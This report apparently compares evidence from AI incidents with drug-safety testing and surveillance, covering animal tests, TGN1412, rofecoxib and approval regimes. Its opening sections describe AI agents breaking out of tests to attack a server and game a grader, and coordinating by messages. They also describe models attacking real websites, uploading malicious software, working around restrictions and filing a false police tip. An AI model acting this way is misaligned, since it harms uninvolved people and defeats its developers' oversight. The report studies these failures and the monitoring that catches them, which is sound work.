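*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he describes. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. If the labs had identified the problem before July, that supports Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable, though it may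 be unfair to sue only one company for a common problem.

Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents were all present before the attack, and an internal team had seen some of the messages in May, although OpenAI describes the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of the three. The flaws in the server's software are a better example of something OpenAI could not have known about in advance. But it was testing whether the models could exploit software flaws, so it had reason to expect them to try to exploit the server's software.

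Several ordinary security practices would have helped. OpenAI could have copied the necessary software into each test environment and removed the connection to the shared server. It could have given each agent separate credentials, or kept the tests stopped after the takeover until it understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has since removed the server from that research environment and barred high-risk tests from accessing the internet, directly or indirectly.

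### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

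The false information does not fully explain this behaviour. When Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic considers these incidents narrow in scope because the models kept to the exercises, did not work together and did not hide what they had done. In some cases a model tried to stop the task.

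Both companies could have prevented these incidents by trying to reach an outside website from the test environment before starting. This check works whether or not anyone can predict how the model would behave online.

On 9 October Anthropic reported a wider set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

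In one of these actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website in July, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The site's operators marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

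Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this failure did not require the most advanced abilities. Claude only needed access to a form connected to a real police department. Anthropic could have used a copy of the website, or let the model read live pages while blocking it from submitting anything. Web developers routinely test forms on copies of their sites to avoid sending real submissions.

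These precautions make tests less realistic. Copied websites may be incomplete or out of date, and a model may detect that they are fake and behave differently. But a test on the live internet can harm people who never agreed to take part. The Philadelphia police did not know they were part of an experiment, whereas drug researchers must get consent from the people they experiment on.

These failures took from two days (the flattery) to about two months (the false tip) to notice. Hundreds of millions of people could see that GPT-4o had changed, and many complained. Users don't see agents working through a long test, so the developer has to look for their mistakes deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the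 task and alerts a person.

### The wider range of incidents

Most AI incidents do not involve agents escaping from tests. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, includes wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, fraud using cloned voices, and self-driving car crashes.

One early entry concerns an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Like OpenAI, Uber had switched off a standard safeguard for a test and relied on another that failed.

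Mia Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the database to identify six ways AI causes harm. In the three intentional ones, people design a system to do harm, misuse a harmless one, or attack one. In the three unintentional ones, the system fails, the people overseeing it fail, or the way an organisation uses it causes harm.

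All six categories are familiar, but that doesn't show that nearly every incident involves a known type of failure. Hoffmann developed the categories by studying incidents that had already happened, so those incidents would fit them. The categories are also so broad that "The AI system failed" covers both a fault that engineers had measured for years and one that nobody had imagined.

The share of incidents that count as a known type of failure therefore depends on how precisely someone describes the failure. A more useful measure would be how often the developer already had a written warning, a relevant test result or an earlier incident of the same kind. News reports rarely contain enough detail to establish this.

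Hoffmann also argues that a model's capabilities are a poor predictor of the harm it will do, because simpler, specialised systems cause harm too. The false tip from Haiku 4.5 is consistent with this. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would not cover many incidents in the database, although those models may still cause the worst ones.

### Surprising behaviour and neglected precautions

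An incident may happen because nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, or because the developer did not take a precaution it knew about. The break-in at Hugging Face involved both. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise an attack to learn about a grader that did not exist. One of the investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

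However, OpenAI only needed to know that agents might cheat and that the server gave them a way out. Communication between agents was a surprise when it first appeared in May, but by July OpenAI had several weeks of evidence about it. The people who could have stopped the tests either had not seen this evidence or had not been persuaded by it.

The other cases fit the second explanation more easily. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had no release test for it. Anthropic and its partner did not make sure that a supposedly isolated environment was isolated. In all three cases, a competent developer could have prevented the incident or made it much less severe with methods that already existed.

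This judgement was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Staff should probably have stopped the test if the alert of 27 June was one of only two, but if there were 2,000, stopping for each one might have made the research impossible. OpenAI's new policy is to pause the activity if its teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which suggests that it now considers the interruptions acceptable.

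Published cases probably overrepresent familiar failures, because developers find incidents by looking for known warning signs and are most likely to miss failures unlike any they have seen before. These cases are therefore good evidence that better practice would prevent some serious incidents, but weak evidence that it would prevent nearly all of them.

### Why incident reports do not give a rate

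Measuring how well best practices work requires counting their successes as well as their failures. If a developer's safeguards stop 999 of 1,000 escape attempts by agents, the public hears about the one they missed. The safeguards then appear to have failed, although they worked 99.9% of the time. Similarly, a company that stops a bad model before release may have no incident to report.

Developers also choose much of what the public learns. OpenAI mentioned its testers' unease about GPT-4o only in its second account, a few days after the first. California alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give them details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these claims yet. Fifteen states have also sought more openness from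 the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than one that does neither. Wijk and colleagues knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some judgement calls in drafting it, but they stand by their findings. Laws now require some incident reports, but a legal duty does not guarantee complete reporting. Doctors, for example, fail to report many drug reactions.

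Even with a complete list of incidents, calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure, meaning how often an incident could have happened. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, or about one in 120 million. This differs from the chance that a model will attack a real system when it can, because transcripts from agents without internet access, which can't attack one, lower the rate without showing that the model is safe.

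It is also unclear what should count as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one break-in, 700 misbehaving agents or thousands of forbidden actions. Trends are easy to misread too. If reported incidents double while the hours that agents work increase tenfold, the rate per hour has fallen by 80%, assuming reporting has not changed.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. To estimate how often misbehaviour occurs, the companies would also have to record how many agents had the relevant access, for how long, and how many attempts their safeguards blocked. Anthropic's new program could supply some of this information, since it alerts a person each time it stops an attempted escape.

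## How well drug trials and surveillance have predicted harm

Drug regulators know how many products they have approved and which later proved more dangerous than expected. Researchers can therefore check how well safety tests, starting with those on animals, predict harm. Nobody can yet do this for AI incidents.

### What animal tests predict

Animal tests can be judged by how many of a drug's toxic effects in people had already appeared in animals. *Animal to human translation*, a review of such comparisons, describes a study of 150 compounds from 12 drug companies. Animals had shown 71% of the 221 toxic effects that people later experienced. Rodents alone had shown 43%, and other animals alone 63%. In a Japanese study of 142 approved drugs, the animal data could have predicted only 48% of 1,256 reactions.

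The results vary by organ. In *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, Liu and Fan (2026) report that animals showed more than 80% of the toxic effects on the blood, gut and heart in an earlier analysis of 150 drugs, but less than 35% of those on the skin. The Japanese study also found that animals predicted effects on the blood well and on the skin badly, but the heart was among its worst-predicted organs. Some human side effects are almost impossible to see in an animal. In Liu and Fan's own data on 7,565 drugs, psychiatric problems made up 5.4% of the adverse events in people taking conventional small-molecule drugs, but less than 1% of the events in animals.

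Companies usually take a drug into human trials because it seemed safe enough in animals, so it matters how well a clean animal test predicts safety in people. Liu and Fan cite a study of 182 drugs in which 86% of clean animal results were followed by clean results in people. They consider this strong evidence of safety. But *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, by critics of animal testing, cites an analysis of more than 3,000 drugs which found that a lack of harm in animals was not a good predictor of safety in people.

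Both findings can be true, because a high percentage may only mean that the harm is uncommon. *Animal to human translation* gives figures for 287 drugs that researchers had tested for cancer in rodents. Of the 161 that caused cancer in rodents, 20% also did so in people. Of the other 126, 90% did not cause cancer in people. These percentages imply that about 45 of the 287 drugs, or 16%, caused cancer in people, so a prediction that none would do so would have been right for 84% of them. A negative rodent test lowered the chance that a drug was carcinogenic in people from 16% to 10%, and a positive test raised it only to 20%.

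### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero was developing for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The antibody activates T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. Suntharalingam et al. (2006), who treated the men, reported in *Cytokine storm in a phase 1 trial of the anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody* that within 90 minutes all six had a cytokine storm, a violent inflammatory reaction in which immune cells release large amounts of the proteins they use to signal to each other. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill. All six survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody drugs.

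The animal tests had not predicted the harm. *TGN1412* reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four consecutive weeks, and that the men received a 500th of that dose. Monkeys had seemed the right animals for the test because the antibody bound strongly to CD28 on their cells but only weakly to the rodent version.

Researchers later found a difference between monkey and human T cells that may explain the disaster. Monkey T cells lose CD28 when they mature into effector memory cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has met before, but human cells keep it. The antibody could therefore activate cells in the men that it could not activate in the monkeys. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* adds that laboratory mice would not have revealed the problem either, because laboratories keep them so clean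 that they never meet the infections that produce these cells.

The British regulator's first inquiry blamed an effect of the drug that animal studies had not predicted, and did not question how the researchers had run the trial, according to Mayor's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* (2006). An expert group under Gordon Duff was more critical, saying the researchers should have given the drug to one man at a time and observed him before dosing the next, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007). The reaction began within 90 minutes, so waiting a few hours after the first man's dose would have spared the other five, and the researchers could have taken this precaution without knowing anything about monkeys' memory cells.

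In 2007, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, issued a guideline on first human trials. It revised the guideline in 2017, after a healthy volunteer died in a 2016 trial in Rennes, France. Nobody had taken the Rennes drug before that trial, but other drugs that block the same enzyme had already been through several human trials, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. Experience with those drugs had not revealed the danger of the Rennes drug.

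*The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* describes two precautions in the revised guideline. In sentinel dosing, one volunteer receives the drug before the rest of the first group. In staggering, researchers wait a set period between dosing one volunteer or small group and dosing the next. Both work best against harms that appear quickly. If a drug injures people only after weeks of use, the whole group may have taken it before the first volunteer falls ill.

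British researchers developed a laboratory test that could have predicted the TGN1412 reaction, as Mayor reported in *Researchers refine in vitro test that will reduce the risk*. The test gave later developers of similar antibodies a way to check for a danger that had not appeared in monkeys.

### How many people take a drug before approval

Later trials find many of the harms that animal tests and Phase I miss, but they too have few participants compared with the number of people who will later take the drug. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (2026), Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues studied 498 new medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people who had taken a medicine before its approval was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

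By the rule of three, a reaction that none of 1,787 people had could still affect up to about one patient in 600. If none of 333 people had it, the limit is about one in 110. Both limits understate the possible risk, because Bouwman and colleagues counted everyone who had taken at least one dose, including healthy volunteers.

Harms that take a long time to appear are harder to rule out. An international guideline from 1994 recommends that companies test drugs for long-term use on at least 1,000 people, including 300 for six months and 100 for a year. It doesn't explain why it chose these numbers. If none of the 100 people develops a particular problem, that problem could still affect about 3% of patients within a year, and the test provides no direct evidence about what happens after that.

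Trials have also been getting smaller. Across all the medicines, the median was about 1,900 people in 2011, but has generally been below 900 since 2017. There tends to be less data on medicines for rare diseases and narrowly defined groups of patients. Approving such a drug early can be reasonable, because larger trials would delay treatment for people who may have no alternative, but doctors then know less about its side effects.

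### Harms found after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of them had a postmarket safety event over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. According to Medical Xpress (2017), a safety event was a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new or stronger boxed warning, or an FDA safety communication. The team counted three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications.

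Other similar studies have used different drugs and definitions. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) covers only withdrawals from the Canadian market. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* (Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2014) counts withdrawals and safety letters to doctors in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers cancer drugs that reached the US market early. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if it improves an indirect measure, such as tumour size, but the company must then confirm the benefit. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) counts every safety-related change to the labels of US drugs for rare diseases.

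| Drugs | Followed until | What counted | Drugs affected | Withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new US drugs, 2001–2010 | February 2017 | Boxed warning, FDA communication or withdrawal | 32% | 3 |
| 185 new EU drugs, 2001–2010 | April 2013 | Safety letter or withdrawal in any of four countries | 53 (29%) | 5 |
| 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | April 2025 | New warning or precaution, boxed warning, FDA communication or withdrawal | 36 (69%) | 2 |
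| 214 US orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | December 2019 | Any safety-related label change, suspension or withdrawal | 148 (69%) | 0 |
| 528 new Canadian drugs, 1990–2009 | October 2013 | Withdrawal | 22 (4%) | 19 |

Two of the other three Canadian withdrawals were of drugs whose benefits no longer seemed to justify their harms, and the third followed vaguely described concerns about clinical trials. One of those two drugs, the sepsis drug drotrecogin alfa, is also among the five European withdrawals, so the number of safety withdrawals depends on who counts them.

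### Why the percentages differ

The definition of a safety problem makes the largest difference to the reported rate. Fan and colleagues found that 69% of 214 orphan drugs had a safety-related label change, but only 14.5% had a severe event, meaning a withdrawal, a suspension, or a new or stronger boxed warning. Only eight drugs, or 3.7%, received their first boxed warning.

The cancer drugs look much worse than Downing's drugs in the table because Mooghali and colleagues counted ordinary warnings and precautions. Downing's team left out ordinary label changes, as a BMJ blog points out. Without those changes, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) would count, since six had new boxed warnings, four had safety communications and two left the market. This is below Downing's 32%, although the cancer drugs also had less time for problems to emerge.

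In Downing's data, drugs with accelerated approval had more safety events than others, so faster approval is not necessarily safe. Biological drugs, psychiatric drugs and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision also had more safety events.

The number of problems a study finds also depends on which regulator's records it uses. Of the 53 European drugs with a letter or withdrawal, the French regulator had acted publicly on 50 and the Spanish one on 21, although they were dealing with largely the same drugs and evidence.

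Longer follow-up also reveals more withdrawals. Half of the Canadian withdrawals came within about three and a half years (1,271 days) of approval. But synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone drug, stayed on sale for 21 years before Canada withdrew it over a link to cancer. Some drugs in Lexchin's study had been on the market for only about three years when the study ended, so more of them may still be withdrawn.

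### Why a label change is not a failed approval

When the FDA adds a warning to a drug, it usually still judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The warning helps doctors decide who should take the drug, at what dose and with which blood tests. Even a severe problem may rule out only some of a drug's uses. The company selling the leukaemia drug ponatinib suspended sales in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots. The drug went back on sale two months later for a narrower group of patients, for whom the benefits still seemed to outweigh the risks.

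The cancer drugs show that counting warnings is a poor way to find bad approvals. Of the 33 drugs whose benefit the FDA later considered confirmed, 26 had received new warnings or precautions, compared with only three of the 11 whose first approved use was later withdrawn. Successful drugs probably accumulate more warnings because more people take them for longer.

Studying a drug's safety more closely also uncovers more problems. Among cancer drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 of 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for these analyses because it already had concerns, so the studies may not explain the whole difference.

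A label change still comes too late to warn patients who have already taken the drug. For the cancer drugs that had a safety action, the first came a median of 2.2 years after approval. Lexchin notes that no public data showed how many Canadians had taken each drug before its withdrawal, although this would be a better measure of the harm than the number of drugs withdrawn.

Over 20 years, the Canadian withdrawal rate stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% for each five-year group of approvals. Lexchin suggests that either safety checks had not become stricter or better surveillance was catching more of the problems that a weaker review let through. But each group had only five to seven withdrawals, so chance could have hidden a fairly large improvement or decline.

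### From a report to a warning

Much of what regulators learn about a drug after approval starts with a spontaneous report, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient tells the regulator or the company that they suspect the drug caused a problem. For example, a doctor might report that a 60-year-old woman developed liver failure three weeks after starting a new medicine. Companies have to pass serious cases on to the regulator quickly.

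Staff then code the report using MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same reaction.

The next step is to check whether the reaction is reported unusually often with this drug. Regulators can rarely tell from the reports how many people took it, so they compare its reports with those for other drugs. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. The numbers in this table are invented.

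| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 30 of the 1,000 reports about drug A (3%) and 500 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs (0.5%), a ratio of 6. The pairing of drug A and liver failure would easily meet a common screening rule, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports and a statistical test suggesting that chance is an unlikely explanation.

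The ratio measures what people report, so it does not mean that drug A makes liver failure six times as likely. If a television programme prompted another 2,000 patients to report that drug A gave them nausea, liver failure would make up 30 of 3,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio would fall to 2, although the drug would be no less dangerous to the liver.

Changes in reporting rules can have similar effects. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) found that reports rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients with prescriptions in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Most of the increase was in non-serious reports from consumers, probably because European rules had begun to require companies to forward them. The rate of serious reports stayed about the same, so German medicines had probably not become more dangerous.

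If a pair stands out, medical reviewers read the individual reports to judge whether the drug caused the reaction. They check whether the patient took the drug before the symptoms began, whether the patient improved after stopping it, whether the symptoms returned when the patient took it again, and whether another illness or medicine could explain them. Checklists such as the Naranjo algorithm turn the answers into a score.

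Reviewers of adverse drug reaction reports often lack the information they need. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite a Japanese study of more than 8,000 reports in which reviewers could not work out how soon the reaction had begun in 15% of cases. In a Brazilian study, only 4.4% of 999 reports were complete enough for reviewers to assess whether the drug had caused the reaction.

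If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator acts, for example by changing the drug's label, but some doctors may not hear about it. Zeitoun and colleagues found that only 20 of the 95 safety letters and withdrawals had been published by all four European regulators they studied. When at least two regulators published the same notice, the median gap between the first and the last was 13 days, so omissions were a bigger problem than delays.

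### What spontaneous reports miss

Aung and colleagues cite a systematic review which estimated that 94% of adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. Even serious reactions go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin peel away. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and the national reporting programme received reports of about 4% of them.

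Dubrall and colleagues suspect that such estimates are out of date, because reporting rules have changed and the number of reports has grown. But most of the growth they measured in Germany was in non-serious reports, so it is little evidence that doctors now report many more of the serious reactions.

Under-reporting need not distort the reporting ratio. If doctors report 6% of every reaction to every drug, all the numbers in the table shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays at 6. But a regulator that doesn't know the reporting rate cannot tell from 30 reports whether 40 patients were harmed or 500. It may also receive no reports of a very rare reaction. If a drug injures ten people and each injury has a 6% chance of being reported, there is a 54% chance that the regulator hears of none of them.

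The reporting system is better at discovering new reactions than at measuring known ones. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 76% of doctors said that one reason for not reporting a reaction was that it was already well known. Doctors were most likely to report serious, previously unknown reactions to new drugs. This is sensible if the aim is discovery, but it makes the reports a poor basis for estimating how often reactions occur.

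The other major obstacle is missing exposure data (here, the number of people who took the drug), as it is with AI incidents. Dubrall and colleagues could divide Germany's reports by the number of patients with a prescription for any drug, but this doesn't give the reporting rate for a particular drug.

### Studies that companies promised to finish

Regulators often approve a drug on the understanding that the company will study the remaining questions. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments about five years later, according to *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014). MedShadow's *Required Postmarketing Studies For New Drugs* describes a larger analysis of 614 studies that the FDA had required in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of them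 and had not started about 20%.

Some unfinished studies are no longer needed. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reported that companies had fulfilled 57 of 128 requirements from the 2008 fiscal year by September 2014, and that the FDA had released them from another 28. Excluding those 28 raises the completion rate from 45% to 57%.

More recent figures are better. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, reports that companies had completed 76 of 88 postmarketing trials for drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2023. The analysis covered only clinical trials, and many of the FDA's requirements are for other kinds of study, so it doesn't show that companies now complete nearly all required studies. Companies published results from 75% of the completed safety trials, compared with 94% of the effectiveness trials.

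Delays matter because these studies often lead the FDA to demand label changes or other safety measures. HHS OIG, the US health department's watchdog, found that about half of the required studies that companies fulfilled in fiscal year 2014 had this result.

Companies also run voluntary trials, but usually for other purposes. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) examined 600 trials of 37 drugs that the FDA had approved without asking for new clinical studies. Only 12% of the trials were limited to the use the FDA had first approved, and 60% tested the drug on other diseases. Half had 44 participants or fewer, too few to learn much about uncommon side effects.

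### Searching health records

The FDA's Sentinel system addresses some of these weaknesses. Analysts can use its insurance claims and health records to count how many people filled a prescription for a drug and how many of them later went to hospital with a heart attack.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200,000 people take a new painkiller for a year and 1,600 have heart attacks, compared with 1,000 of 200,000 similar people taking an older painkiller. The rates are 0.8% and 0.5%, so the new drug is associated with three extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients each year. Spontaneous reports could easily miss this increase, because doctors see heart attacks often and would have no particular reason to blame the painkiller.

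The two groups may differ in ways that the records don't show. If doctors prefer the new painkiller for patients with weak stomachs, and those patients also smoke more, smoking could account for the extra heart attacks. Analysts can adjust for age and diagnoses, but many records contain little information about smoking or diet. Skydel and colleagues therefore think such data should only complement clinical trials.

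Sentinel also depends on patients getting medical care and on someone recording the right diagnosis. It can do little to detect mild confusion that patients never mention to a doctor, or the harms of a drug that only a few hundred people take.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused a fairly common harm that still took years to establish. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers, so Merck developed rofecoxib to act mainly on COX-2. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Canada followed in October.

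There was already a theoretical reason for concern. In 1999 pharmacologists reported that drugs of this kind reduce the body's production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent blood clots. A clot in a heart artery can cause a heart attack.

The first strong evidence came from Merck's VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel problems, as Merck had hoped. But 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen. The journal article included only 17 of the 20.

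Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. VIGOR was a serious warning, but it could not establish how dangerous the normal dose was, because the patients had taken twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use and the 24 heart attacks were too few for a precise estimate.

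Regulators added warnings to rofecoxib but left it on sale. Lexchin dates Canada's first serious warning to 19 April 2002, about 17 months after the VIGOR article, and the US label changed the same month. Many doctors kept prescribing the drug, and in 2003 it was the tenth most frequently prescribed medicine in Canada.

The missing comparison with a placebo came from APPROVe, a Merck trial whose main purpose was to test whether rofecoxib could stop bowel polyps from returning. About 2,600 people took either a normal dose of rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, nearly five years after Canada had approved it and two and a half years after the Canadian warning.

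The difference in APPROVe was about seven extra cases per 1,000 patients each year. If a drug caused an otherwise unknown disease at that rate, a year-long trial with 1,000 patients would almost certainly reveal it. The heart attacks rofecoxib caused were much harder to identify because older people often have them anyway.

A long placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks could have given an answer sooner if it had been set up as soon as the VIGOR results were known. However, arthritis patients would have been reluctant to take a placebo for years, and Merck had little financial incentive to look for a danger in one of its best-selling drugs. The FDA had limited power to force the company to run such a trial. In 2007, Congress gave the agency broader authority to require safety studies.

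A system like Sentinel might have helped, since a heart attack usually results in a hospital bill. Analysts could have tested the theory that naproxen was unusually protective by comparing rofecoxib with several older painkillers. They would still have had to persuade regulators that the patients taking each drug were similar enough to compare.

### What kind of success this is

Drug regulation is fairly good at limiting uncertainty about common harms. If a new and distinctive side effect affects one patient in 50, a trial with 1,787 people should include about 36 cases. Mandatory studies of drugs already on sale in South Korea offer some support. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* lists four studies, covering different areas of medicine, in which no more than 0.1% of patients had an unexpected serious reaction that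 doctors suspected the drug had caused. But in one of the four, 12% of patients had some reaction missing from the label.

Even when a drug surprises regulators, the type of harm is usually familiar. Of the 19 Canadian safety withdrawals, seven involved the heart or circulation and six the liver. Researchers had known for decades how to look for both kinds of damage, but they had not established that these drugs would cause it often enough to outweigh their benefits.

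Regulators could not reliably use knowledge of how a drug works to predict which organ it would harm. Canada withdrew three drugs that target COX-2, and Lexchin gives a different main reason for each: rofecoxib for its effects on the heart, valdecoxib for skin reactions and lumiracoxib for liver damage. Canada approved lumiracoxib two years after rofecoxib's withdrawal, and a regulator that had learned from rofecoxib to study the heart more closely could still have missed lumiracoxib's effect on the liver.

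Drug regulators therefore do not foresee every side effect, and their estimates of a new drug's risks are provisional. Their safety record depends heavily on revising those estimates as more people take the drug, and on being able to restrict or withdraw it. Lexchin advises doctors to be especially cautious with newly marketed drugs, whose risk estimates are least certain.

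## Which parts of drug regulation could carry over to frontier AI

According to Carpenter and Ezell, a 1906 law let the US government carry out inspections and remove harmful drugs from the market, but companies did not yet need permission to launch most new drugs.

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill company released a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Salvador recounts the case in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it also required proof that they worked.

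Governments can therefore adopt the parts of drug regulation one at a time. Whether a part would work for AI depends on what makes it work in medicine.

### The conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that allow the FDA to approve or reject drugs. The agency can identify the product and the firm responsible for it, and it has ways to measure the likely harms. It can see when a firm develops or tests a drug, and it can stop unapproved sales. There are few enough firms for the agency to oversee, and doctors, insurers and other institutions help enforce the rules.

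Carpenter and Ezell also give four reasons AI fits this system badly: the product is hard to define, many harms have no known probability, harm can spread, and several companies may share responsibility for one system.

Of the conditions, frontier AI comes closest to meeting the one about firms. Training one of the most capable models is so expensive that few companies do it, and CAISI already has agreements with five of them. But a hospital or software company may build on another company's model, adding its own instructions, tools and filters. It then controls part of the risk but knows much less about the model than the developer does.

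An AI product is harder to identify than a drug. Reports from thousands of patients taking a drug all concern the same molecule, but an AI developer can change a model's weights, standing instructions or tools at any time. The regulator would have to review applications constantly if every change counted as a new product, but if no change did, the approval would soon describe a model that was no longer in use.

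Regulators also have to know which harms to measure. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators use to see whether an institution would survive a crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crash but did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

A drug's side effects mostly affect the person who takes it, whereas a model that helps one person write malicious software can harm thousands of people who have never used the model. National approval gives little protection if people can get a model with the same ability from a developer abroad. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think agreement between countries matters far more for AI than for drugs.

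The FDA can see drug trials because companies must notify it before giving a new drug to people, and the trials involve hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. A regulator would need a large staff to check that developers had run the required tests properly. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while CAISI had about 30 staff in May 2026. Thirty people cannot closely follow the work of five large companies, even though there are far fewer frontier developers than banks.

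Large training runs need so much computing power that data centre owners could report them, but modifying a finished model takes much less and is harder to detect. Enforcement after release is also weaker for AI than for drugs, because insurers generally won't pay for unapproved drugs, which makes them hard to sell, and nobody plays a similar role in the market for AI.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles to requiring approval for frontier AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think new policies or changes in the industry could still create the conditions that approval needs. Since they wrote in 2024, developers have become better at measuring common failures, for example through OpenAI's replays of old conversations, but they have made much less progress on measuring catastrophic risk.

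### Turning drug trials into AI trials

An AI regulator could copy the sequence of drug trials roughly as follows.

| Drug stage | Possible AI stage | What it could reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animals | Tests in an isolated environment, and replays of old conversations | Abilities and common failures | The model may recognise the test or escape |
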